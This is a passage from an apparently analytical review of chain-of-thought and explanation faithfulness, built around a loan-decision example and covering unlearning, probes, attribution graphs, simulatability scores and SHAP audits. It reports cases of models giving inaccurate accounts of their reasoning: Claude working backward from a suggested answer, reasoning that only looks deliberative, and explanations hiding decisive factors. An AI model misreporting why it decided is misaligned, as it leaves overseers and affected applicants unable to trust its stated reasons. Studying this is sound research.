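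Unreadable answers would raise measured necessity, so this problem doesn't cast doubt on the low figures. But the claim that reinforcement learning causes the difference needs a new test.

### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

Suppose the loan model declines anyone who has either heavy debts or missed payments. The applicant in 00417 has both, and the reasoning has a sentence on each. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the decision, because the other problem is enough for a refusal. These results suggest that the text doesn't matter, though the model may be using both sentences. The lender would have to delete both together to find out.

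Even then, the model could find the debts and missed payments in the application. The lender would also have to hide those entries to test whether the model can use the sentences.

Basu and Chakraborty argue that such redundancy can't explain their results, but they misread their own inequality. They reason that if a model has *k* separate routes to an answer and each is enough on its own, necessity is at most 1/*k*. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 percent would require at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. The inequality in fact implies at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to bring necessity down to zero, as the loan example shows.

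Redundancy also complicates the causal relevance criterion that Barez and colleagues proposed, which says that reversing a step should change the answer. Both sentences in this example would fail the criterion, although an explanation that left out either one would be incomplete.

Sufficiency has a different problem. Reasoning often contains a sentence that nearly states the answer, such as "so the risk of default is high," and that sentence alone is enough for the model to give the same answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) identifies such sentences as shortcuts because they distort the measure.

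### Erasing a step from the model

Deleting a sentence from the written reasoning doesn't remove the information in it from the model's parameters. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the model itself. Working on one sentence of the reasoning at a time, they adjusted the parameters to make the model less likely to generate that sentence, which is meant to erase the information in it. They then had the model answer the question again without writing out any reasoning.

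Let *p*(*a*) be the original model's probability for its answer *a*, and *p*ᵢ(*a*) the probability after the researchers erase sentence *i*. The importance of that sentence is

*p*(*a*) − *p*ᵢ(*a*).

The whole chain counts as faithful if erasing at least one of its sentences makes the model choose a different answer. Across 16 combinations of four small models and four question sets, this happened for 22 to 71 percent of questions, while inserting mistakes into the text changed 16 to 65 percent of answers. Erasure changed more answers than mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations, which suggests that edits to the text alone can miss reasoning the model uses.

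After the edits, the models gave the same answers to about 95 percent or more of other questions from the same set, and their MMLU scores barely changed. The more successfully an edit erased a sentence, the more often the answer changed, which Tutek and colleagues interpret as evidence that the reasoning was generally faithful. But a more forceful edit could also change more answers by damaging related knowledge.

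If the answer does not change, the edit may have failed to erase the information, the model may have reached the same answer another way, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds.

The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, a restriction that Zaman and Srivastava also note. In these cases the model could reach its answer without the text, and the test checks whether the text still describes knowledge that the model used. A chain of thought can therefore pass this test and fail all the tests that edit the text.

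For a loan decision, the method would apply to only part of the reasoning. The two missed payments are in the application, so changing the model's parameters cannot erase them. A lender could try to erase the learned generalization that people who miss payments tend to default, but would need access to the parameters.

### Which steps matter and which only look important

Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well individual sentences supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the sentences' measured importance.

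In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked language models to do a similar job. They define a step's importance as the change it makes to the model's chance of reaching the answer it eventually gave. To measure this, they let the model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. The difference is what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

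A(*s*, *r*) = Q(*s*, *r*) − V(*s*).

Here *s* is the text so far and *r* is the next step. V is the share of continuations from *s* that reach the answer, and Q is the share once the text includes *r*. If 30 of 50 continuations that start just before the sentence about missed payments lead to a refusal, and 45 of 50 that start just after it do, the sentence's advantage is 0.90 − 0.60, or 0.30.

The researchers applied this mainly to small Qwen3 models solving math problems. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95 percent sure that it changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one set of responses, only 1.8 percent of steps qualified. Steps with similar wording can have very different effects. In one solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the chance didn't change. When it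 later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from 52 to 94 percent.

The models that judged the steps could see the full text but not these measurements. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing would score about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score about 0.5 to 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best judge without special training reached about a ninth of a perfect judge's score. Judges trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers but at most 0.10 on solutions with correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the text may contain little information about which steps matter.

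If loan officers are no better at this, their opinion of which sentence in a paragraph was decisive is poor evidence. But a step with an advantage of zero can still be useful. If a model almost always calculates a debt ratio correctly, writing the correct figure of "41 percent" barely changes the chance of refusal, even though writing "14 percent" would have led to approval. Du and colleagues make the same point about steps in a logic problem.

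This also limits their conclusion that some problems are effectively solved before the response begins. They base it on the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step, which rose from 24 to 61 percent with the reasoning mode switched on. But they estimated that likelihood by letting the model reason to the end, so the estimate can't distinguish a model that already has the answer from one that reliably works it out.

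However, measuring advantage can add information to a hint test. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 stories and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58 percent of responses had at least one consequential step, but with a cue toward one verdict, only 15 percent did. Similarly, a loan model's reasoning might openly mention an underwriter's note, yet contain no step likely to change the decision.

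### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity as numbers

Instead of editing sentences, Jia and colleagues block connections inside the model. If the answer can't draw directly on the application, the researchers get a probability that depends on the reasoning, p(*a* | *c*). If it can't draw on the reasoning, they get p(*a* | *x*). They compare these with the ordinary probability, p(*a* | *x*, *c*), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ:

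- Sufficiency: H(*a* | *c*), the uncertainty that remains for a separate model that reads only the reasoning. It should be low.
- Completeness: D(p(*a* | *x*, *c*) ‖ p(*a* | *c*)), the effect of blocking the application. It should be low.
- Necessity: D(p(*a* | *x*, *c*) ‖ p(*a* | *x*)), the effect of blocking the reasoning. It should be high.

Suppose the loan model normally declines with probability 0.90. The figure is 0.60 with the application blocked and 0.85 with the reasoning blocked. For two possible decisions, the divergence in bits is

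D = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

where *p* is 0.90 and *q* is the probability after blocking. Blocking the application gives 0.33 bits and blocking the reasoning 0.02. The decision depends on something in the application that the reasoning didn't pass on, and it hardly depends on the reasoning at all. If the separate model is 95 percent sure of a refusal after reading the paragraph without its verdict, the remaining uncertainty is 0.29 bits. The reasoning therefore points clearly to the decision without having much to do with it.

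A second way to measure completeness and necessity uses gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to the model's internal representation of each token would affect the answer. If *g*ₜ is the size of that effect for token *t*, then

direct dependence = sum of *g*ₜ over the application ÷ sum of *g*ₜ over all tokens

necessity = sum of *g*ₜ over the reasoning ÷ sum of *g*ₜ over all tokens.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues tested them on two models whose answers had changed because of a hint. Judges found that the first model acknowledged the hint 89.4 percent of the time and the second 54.3 percent. Sufficiency and the gradient measures both ranked the first model as more faithful, but necessity based on blocking ranked the second higher. Completeness based on blocking became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer, as a loan model often would be. Jia and colleagues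 therefore prefer gradients, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence, since a useless measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly.

Blocking the direct connection to the application also doesn't remove all information about it. The model computed its internal representations of the reasoning while it had access to the application, so these representations might still carry information about the postcode to the decision.

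### Tracing the computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to trace the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Single units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognizable concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the answer. They then suppressed groups of features in Claude itself to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

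Their graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that exchange showed the same two paths.

Claude described carrying a digit, but the graph contains no such step, so the explanation seems unsound as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues treat it only as incomplete. Claude also gave the explanation after its answer, so it doesn't show that a chain of thought would be wrong in the same way.

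In another example, Claude does reason before answering. The researchers gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer as 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. According to the graph, it divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning led to those instead. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and a wrong suggestion didn't change the result.

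A loan model could work backward from an underwriter's note in the same way and write "the risk of default is high" because that sentence leads to a refusal.

The graphs also show intermediate steps that the model never writes. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient's symptoms to Claude and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested decreased appetite instead, which would fit a different diagnosis. A model might classify a loan applicant in a similar way, going from the facts to a category such as "overextended borrower" and then to a refusal, without writing any reasoning.

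This is the closest look at a model's computation in any of these studies, but it falls well short of an audit. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The replacement model only approximates the original. The method doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt and not another, so it couldn't show why Claude used the suggested answer at all. The researchers also knew in advance what they were looking for.

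### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers the model computes at each token. Researchers train the probe on activations from many responses, then apply it partway through new ones to test whether the model's internal state already contains the answer. A lender with an open-weight model could train a probe on thousands of past applications. If the probe predicted "Decline" with 95 percent probability after the sentence about income, the later sentences might have had little to do with the decision.

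Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, built such probes for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. A probe that read a single token did little better than chance. Their successful version gives each token *t* a learned weight αₜ and makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the activations *h*ₜ,

Σ αₜ*h*ₜ,

so it can pick out the few places where the answer shows up. They compared the probes with two other methods. One stopped the model early and made it answer, as in the truncation test. The other gave the partial reasoning to a separate model, which reported whether the text had indicated a final answer yet.

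On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probes could predict the final answer well before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 responses by R1, the probe gave one answer at least 90 percent probability throughout the reasoning. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

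On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, by contrast, neither the probe nor the separate reader could at first predict R1's answer much better than chance, and their accuracy rose together as the reasoning went on. The difference between their rates of improvement is 0 when the text reveals the answer as fast as the probe finds it. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so part of the gap remained on the harder questions. Smaller versions of R1 also took longer to reach a predictable answer on MMLU.

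Other reasoning models show a similar pattern. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning typically shifts from tentative guesses to a stable answer at some point, often in a single step. Later steps did not change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues without revealing an answer that the probe can already detect. A probe can't establish the pretense that this word suggests, or even that the model is using the information the probe has found. A statistical scorecard could predict the loan model's decisions from the application alone, before the model had run. A probe might likewise detect the missed payments in the activations and predict a refusal before the model has combined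 them with anything else. To show that the model uses the information, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

Stopping the model early gives the probe some support, because on MMLU the interrupted model often gave the same answer as it did after its full reasoning. But the model can still change an early answer. In one question about Python programming, the probe's confidence had reached 90 percent for an answer that fit an older version. R1 then wrote about the difference between versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. Reasoning that usually confirms a first guess can therefore still be a useful check, as when a loan officer rereads a file.

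The text is also more informative when the model changes course. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared about twice as often per step in R1's responses when the probe's confidence did not stay high throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found that changes in the text did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction.

Finally, a probe that predicts "Decline" doesn't show why the model reached that decision. The model might have decided early because of the missed payments, in which case the paragraph would give the right reason, or because of the postcode. Researchers could train another probe to detect the postcode, but it would probably succeed whether or not the postcode affected the decision, because the postcode is in the application.

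### When a classification needs the written steps

The tests on algebra, addition and exam questions suggest that a model's answer is most likely to depend on its written reasoning when the model can't do the task without it. Many classification tasks don't require written reasoning. GPT-4.1 labeled financial news more accurately without it, and a loan application with four facts requires little working out. A model can go straight from those facts to "Decline," so the reasoning it writes before answering may be accurate but doesn't have to be.

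A lender can roughly estimate how much its model's decisions depend on the written reasoning by running the same applications twice, once with reasoning and once with the model forced to answer in one word. If 960 of 1,000 decisions match, the model could usually have reached its decision without the reasoning. The reasoning could have changed the other 40, though some would differ between any two runs by chance.

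Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with either one clear signal or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three general-purpose models, deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed the answer 3 to 18 percent of the time with one signal and 28 to 35 percent with conflicting signals. A loan model's prediction might likewise depend more on its written reasoning when an applicant has a high income but several missed payments.

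The model probably also uses its written reasoning for long calculations. If the lender supplied a year of bank statements instead of a debt ratio, the model might have to add up the payments in writing before assessing them. Changing the total in the reasoning should then change the decision, and an officer who checked the arithmetic would be checking something the model had used.

But a chain of thought can be essential for calculating the debt ratio and still omit the postcode's influence. Adding up a year of payments takes many steps, whereas a model can count a postcode against an applicant without writing anything down. Harder applications would therefore make the reasoning more informative about the calculations but no more likely to reveal the postcode's influence, which a lender most needs to find.

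## Experiments that use an explanation to predict the model's other decisions

A lender can also test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's other decisions, which doesn't require editing the explanation or looking inside the model. If the paragraph about the applicant in 00417 shows how the model decides, reading it should make someone better at predicting decisions about similar applicants. Suppose a second applicant has the same income and the same two missed payments, but a debt ratio of 25 percent. Someone who knows only that the model declined the first applicant has to guess, while someone who has also read that debts of 41 percent leave "little room for another monthly payment" might predict an approval. The lender then runs the second application through the model and compares the decision with both predictions.

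Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability, because the reader simulates the model on a counterfactual input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test as two predictions. In the loan notation they are

first prediction = P(*x*, *a*, *x*′)

second prediction = P(*x*, *a*, *e*, *x*′),

where P is the predictor, *x* the first application, *a* the model's decision on it, *e* the explanation and *x*′ the second application. The explanation is useful if the second prediction is right more often than the first.

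### Early tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran this before-and-after comparison with 32 undergraduates. The students predicted how neural networks would classify movie reviews and census records, with explanations from five algorithms. LIME, a feature attribution method, raised the students' accuracy on the census records by 11 points. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised their accuracy on counterfactual inputs by 9.5 points. No other improvement was statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

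An explanation often gives away its own answer, so Hase and Bansal never asked the students to predict an answer whose explanation they had just read. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects for this in tests where the explanation and the prediction concern the same input. It separates explanations that give away the answer, such as one ending "so the risk of default is high", from those that don't. It then calculates the gain in each group and averages the two.

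*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. In one case GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions, the answers people inferred from an explanation matched the model's real answers about 80 percent of the time. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made no clear difference. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the model's answers (0.01, where 1 is perfect).

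Chen and colleagues did not measure accuracy without explanations, so the 80 percent doesn't show how much the explanations helped. If a loan model usually treats similar applicants alike, a reader could reach 80 percent by always predicting the same decision as the first.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation helps to predict its other decisions. They tested 18 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of inputs from each of seven datasets. Two of the datasets are close to finance. In one, the model predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and in the other, it predicts whether someone contacted in a bank's marketing campaign opened a term deposit. The rest cover heart disease, diabetes, breast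 cancer, employees who leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

Other researchers had often made counterfactual inputs by inserting words or changing one fact, which can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues instead paired existing records that differed in at most two details. Five of the datasets contain real records, the employee data are synthetic, and the team generated the dilemmas.

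For each pair, the test has four steps:

1. The model answers the question about the first person and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees both records and the first answer, and predicts how the model will answer for the second person.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The model answers for the second person, which shows whether each prediction was right.

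The researchers averaged the results of five predictors. Their score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the score is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.30. The explanations reduced errors by a net 30 percent. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

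Explanations from all 18 models helped. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which gives scores of 11 to 37 percent. These are the results for six models, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
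| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The smallest models did worst, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. The subject mattered more, with scores averaging 42.8 percent across all models for diabetes and 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of several small models made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent.

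### How much the predictors learned

The explanations improved the predictions partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model gave both people the same answer, the predictor gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrongly predicted a change 35.4 percent of the time without the explanation and 18.2 percent of the time with it.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this could account for the whole gain. Let *s* be the share of pairs in which the answer stayed the same, and *d* the change, in points, in how often the predictor was right about the other pairs. The overall gain for gpt-oss-20b was 10.9 points, so

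10.9 = 17.2*s* + *d*(1 − *s*).

If the answer stayed the same in more than 63 percent of pairs, *d* is negative. This seems likely, because the people in each pair differ in at most two details. The explanations would then have prevented false alarms but made this predictor slightly worse at spotting answers that did change, which a lender needs to spot when looking for the effect of a postcode.

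The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Their normalized scores were also lower, at about 23 percent against 33 to 36 percent for the others. A more capable predictor might therefore gain even less, although Mayne and colleagues think it might also extract more from the explanations.

Predictors can also guess well by doing the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of small text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given the category names but no examples or explanations, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and adding explanations changed few of their predictions. In the test by Mayne and colleagues,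 what the predictor already knows raises accuracy both with and without the explanation, so it can't produce a gain by itself. It could, however, hide a gain if the predictor ignored a useful explanation.

People may learn less from explanations than models do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a test in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4 percent without explanations and 63.4 percent with them, a difference of 14 predictions out of 700 that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Two language models that predicted answers from a wider set of explanations gained about 15 and 30 percentage points in accuracy, and the weaker model gained more. An explanation's high score with model predictors is therefore poor evidence that a loan officer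 would learn from it how the loan model decides.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

Any sensible paragraph about an applicant might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had given for the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put the most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude put the most weight on her having a low salary and an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. A second employee had a higher degree and had been there longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about the second employee when they had that model's explanation, and were wrong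 when they had the other model's.

Such clear cases were not typical. Averaged by model family, NSG was 30 to 36 percent with a model's own explanations and 28 to 33 percent with borrowed ones. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 points, or roughly one more correct prediction in a hundred. It is statistically significant, so a model's own explanation does help more than a borrowed argument for the same answer. But borrowed explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the model they were predicting.

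Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, meaning information that an outside observer can't get. Their comparison with other models doesn't establish this, because those models were explaining their own answers and knew nothing about the model whose decisions were being predicted. An outsider who had studied that model's past decisions might have done as well.

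*Would this change your answer?* describes a test closer to that one. The researchers trained two small models, from Alibaba and Meta, on the same examples to predict how edits to a prompt would change the behavior of one of them. The model predicting itself did no better than the other one. Other researchers have found a self-knowledge advantage for the same two models in hint tests, so it is still unclear whether a model can learn to predict itself better than another model can. A bank could get useful explanations either way, but if another model can learn as much, the bank could also train a separate model on its records of past decisions.

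### Misleading explanations, and race, sex and age

For 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading them. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but some may only have failed to help, because the count includes any cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

One of GPT-5.2's explanations was certainly misleading. In the scenario, a self-driving car with failed brakes could either continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping the current course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same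 switch. Each model answered each version only once, so either switch could be due to chance, but a preference for saving women would account for both.

To find out which details were behind such failures, Mayne and colleagues calculated a relative risk for each one:

relative risk = P(misleading | detail changed) / P(misleading | detail unchanged).

In the income data, the figure was 1.60 for education, 1.29 for occupation, and about 1.0 for race, sex and age, so misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed. The researchers infer that models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated factors, and are not hiding social bias.

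That is some reassurance for a lender, but the measure is indirect. The two people in a pair differ in at most two details, so if race differs, at most one other detail can. A detail with no influence might therefore be expected to score below 1, and a score of 1.0 could conceal a small effect. The average can also conceal individual failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a never-married white woman earned more than $50,000. Its explanation called her managerial job the dominant factor and mentioned neither race nor marital status. Yet the model predicted that a divorced Black woman with the same job, age and education did not earn more than $50,000. Since both details changed, it is unclear from this pair which one mattered, and a lender would have to change each separately to find out.

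Explanations also seem least informative on questions where social bias matters most. The score on the moral dilemmas was low, and Mayne and colleagues also tested questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4 percent on these and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9 percent, compared with about 35 percent for each across the main datasets. If a postcode stands in for race in a loan decision, these low scores may be a better guide than the main results to how much the model's explanation would reveal.

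### Why better prediction doesn't identify the cause

Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the model gave its answer before or after its explanation. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, but can still help predict the model's other decisions. The improvement in prediction therefore measures how much the explanation reveals about the model's decisions in general, and doesn't show that the stated steps produced any of them.

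The researchers also repeated the test with the Qwen 3 models' chains of thought. Although this text could have influenced the models' answers, it was less useful for predicting their other answers than the explanations written for the reader in the final responses. The chains of thought averaged 722 words, more than five times the length of the explanations, and only the explanations had to name the most important factors.

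An explanation can even earn a high score when it cites the wrong factor. Suppose the loan model declines everyone in 00417 and approves everyone else, but its explanation cites heavy debts. The lender compares the applicant with 100 similar people, of whom 85 either live in 00417 and have heavy debts or live elsewhere and have light debts. A predictor that follows the explanation and uses only debts will be right 85 times. If it would have been right 70 times without the explanation, the score is 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.50. None of the 18 models scored that high overall.

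Such errors are harder to catch with real records, because many details in them are correlated. Changing only the postcode would expose this error. Mayne and colleagues object, fairly, that changing one detail at a time misses how details combine, so a lender would need to test with both real records and single-detail changes.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this property faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do something, and cites Hase and Bansal's work under utility. An explanation that attributes a decision to debts when it was based on postcode could still score 0.50, so utility seems the better label for what the score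 measures.

### What an average gain offers one applicant

A rise in accuracy from 70 to 79 percent could mean that explanations corrected 15 predictions in 100 and made 6 others wrong. The applicant in 00417 cannot tell from the score which group their explanation belongs to. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

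Averages are especially uninformative about a factor that rarely decides the outcome. Suppose the postcode changes the model's decision in 3 pairs out of 100, and the explanations describe everything else perfectly but never mention it. Predictors would be right 97 percent of the time. If they had been right 70 percent of the time without explanations, the score would be 0.90, even though every applicant whose postcode was decisive had received the wrong reasons.

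The applicant could ask the model whether another postcode would have changed the decision, but the answer may be uninformative. *Would this change your answer?* showed models a hint they had received and asked whether their answer would be different without it. Qwen3-8B nearly always said yes, whether or not the hint had mattered. A much larger Qwen model nearly always said no when the hint was a user's opinion. On exam questions, it failed to identify most of the hints that had mattered. Training improved the models' answers about the effect of hints.

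### How this fits with the hint tests

These results look much better than those of many hint tests, in which models often left out the cue that had changed their answer. But hint tests check whether a model mentions a planted cue, whereas Mayne and colleagues varied ordinary details that a model would naturally discuss, such as education or blood pressure, and their prompt asked for the important ones. A loan model could describe fairly well how it weighs debts and missed payments and still leave out an underwriter's note that had changed its decision.

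Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Would this change your answer?* tested many cases in which the behavior was unusual and the prompt open-ended. Predictors that read an untrained model's own account of its behavior did no better in these cases than predictors that saw only the conversation. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because two of the code's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min." With neutral names, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

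The researchers suggest that the tasks may explain the difference from the positive result, since Mayne and colleagues used short records with a fixed list of details. An application with four facts resembles those records, but a loan file with a year of bank statements and emails is more like the open-ended prompts. A lender would have to repeat the prediction test on such files before relying on the positive result.

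## Audits of language models on loan, bankruptcy and market decisions

Few of the experiments so far involved a financial decision. Real loan files are confidential, so researchers who audit language models in finance mostly use public records of loans, company accounts and share prices. To check a model's stated reasons against its decisions, they need a separate measure of how much each fact affected the decision. Many use SHAP, a feature attribution method that estimates Shapley values.

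### Dividing a refusal between two facts

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a lender gives its model only two facts about the applicant in 00417, the debt ratio and the postcode. The lender runs the model four times, once for each combination of the applicant's own values and those of a typical applicant.

| Values taken from the application | Chance of refusal |
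|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Debt ratio only | 0.40 |
| Postcode only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The debt ratio raises the chance of refusal by 0.20 if the lender fills it in before the postcode, and by 0.60 if afterward. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. The postcode adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its value is 0.30. The two values add up to 0.70, the whole difference in the chance of refusal between this applicant and a typical one.

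With *n* facts, the Shapley value of fact *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the facts in the set *S* come from the application. The sum covers every set that leaves out fact *i*. The factorial term is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

A Shapley value can differ from the effect of changing one fact. With a typical postcode, this applicant's chance of refusal would fall from 0.90 to 0.40, a drop of 0.50. The postcode's Shapley value is only 0.30 because the method splits the effect of the combination equally between the two facts. An applicant who asks whether another postcode would have helped needs to know the drop of 0.50.

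The calculation also takes much more computing as the number of facts grows. Four facts have 16 combinations, but 21 facts have more than two million, so researchers sample a few orders and accept some error.

### Self-described effects on loans and bankruptcies

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP to test whether models can describe how they use each fact in a record. Four open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters used three sets of records to predict which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which US borrowers would repay their loans, and which finance workers in Hong Kong would lose their licenses.

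For each case, the model gave a probability without an explanation. The researchers estimated SHAP values for 250 cases from each set, which took about 440 model calls per borrower and 1.3 million in total. They classified a feature's effect as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise with the feature, negative if they tended to fall, and neutral if the correlation was between −0.1 and 0.1. In a separate prompt, they asked the model whether the named feature's impact would be positive, neutral or negative.

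The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that matched the SHAP result when the prompt also asked for a brief reason. Random answers would match about 33 percent of the time.

| Model | Bankruptcy | Loans | Licenses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.0 | 66.7 | 40.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 58.3 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.0 | 58.3 | 33.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 29.4 |

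Asking for a reason raised every model's average agreement by about 2 to 8 points. The researchers call this improvement consistent, but agreement fell in 4 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. Each dataset had only 12 to 20 numerical features, so a few answers could shift a score considerably.

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models based their explanations on what the feature names imply. A word like "profit" sounds favorable, however the model uses the number. Qwen described a positive effect for the feature that mattered most to its bankruptcy predictions, although the SHAP values fell steeply as the feature rose. Mistral made the same mistake about its own most important feature. The researchers recommend testing this idea by replacing the names with neutral labels, but they report no such test.

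Some models may also have misread the question. In the bankruptcy data, the "positive" outcome is going bankrupt. A model that says profit has a positive impact may mean that profit is good for the company, and the researchers would score this as an error. In the loan data, the positive outcome is repayment, so both readings lead to the same answer. Agreement was higher on loans, as one would expect if some models misread the question. It averaged 52 percent on loans, 36 percent on bankruptcies and 40 percent on licenses.

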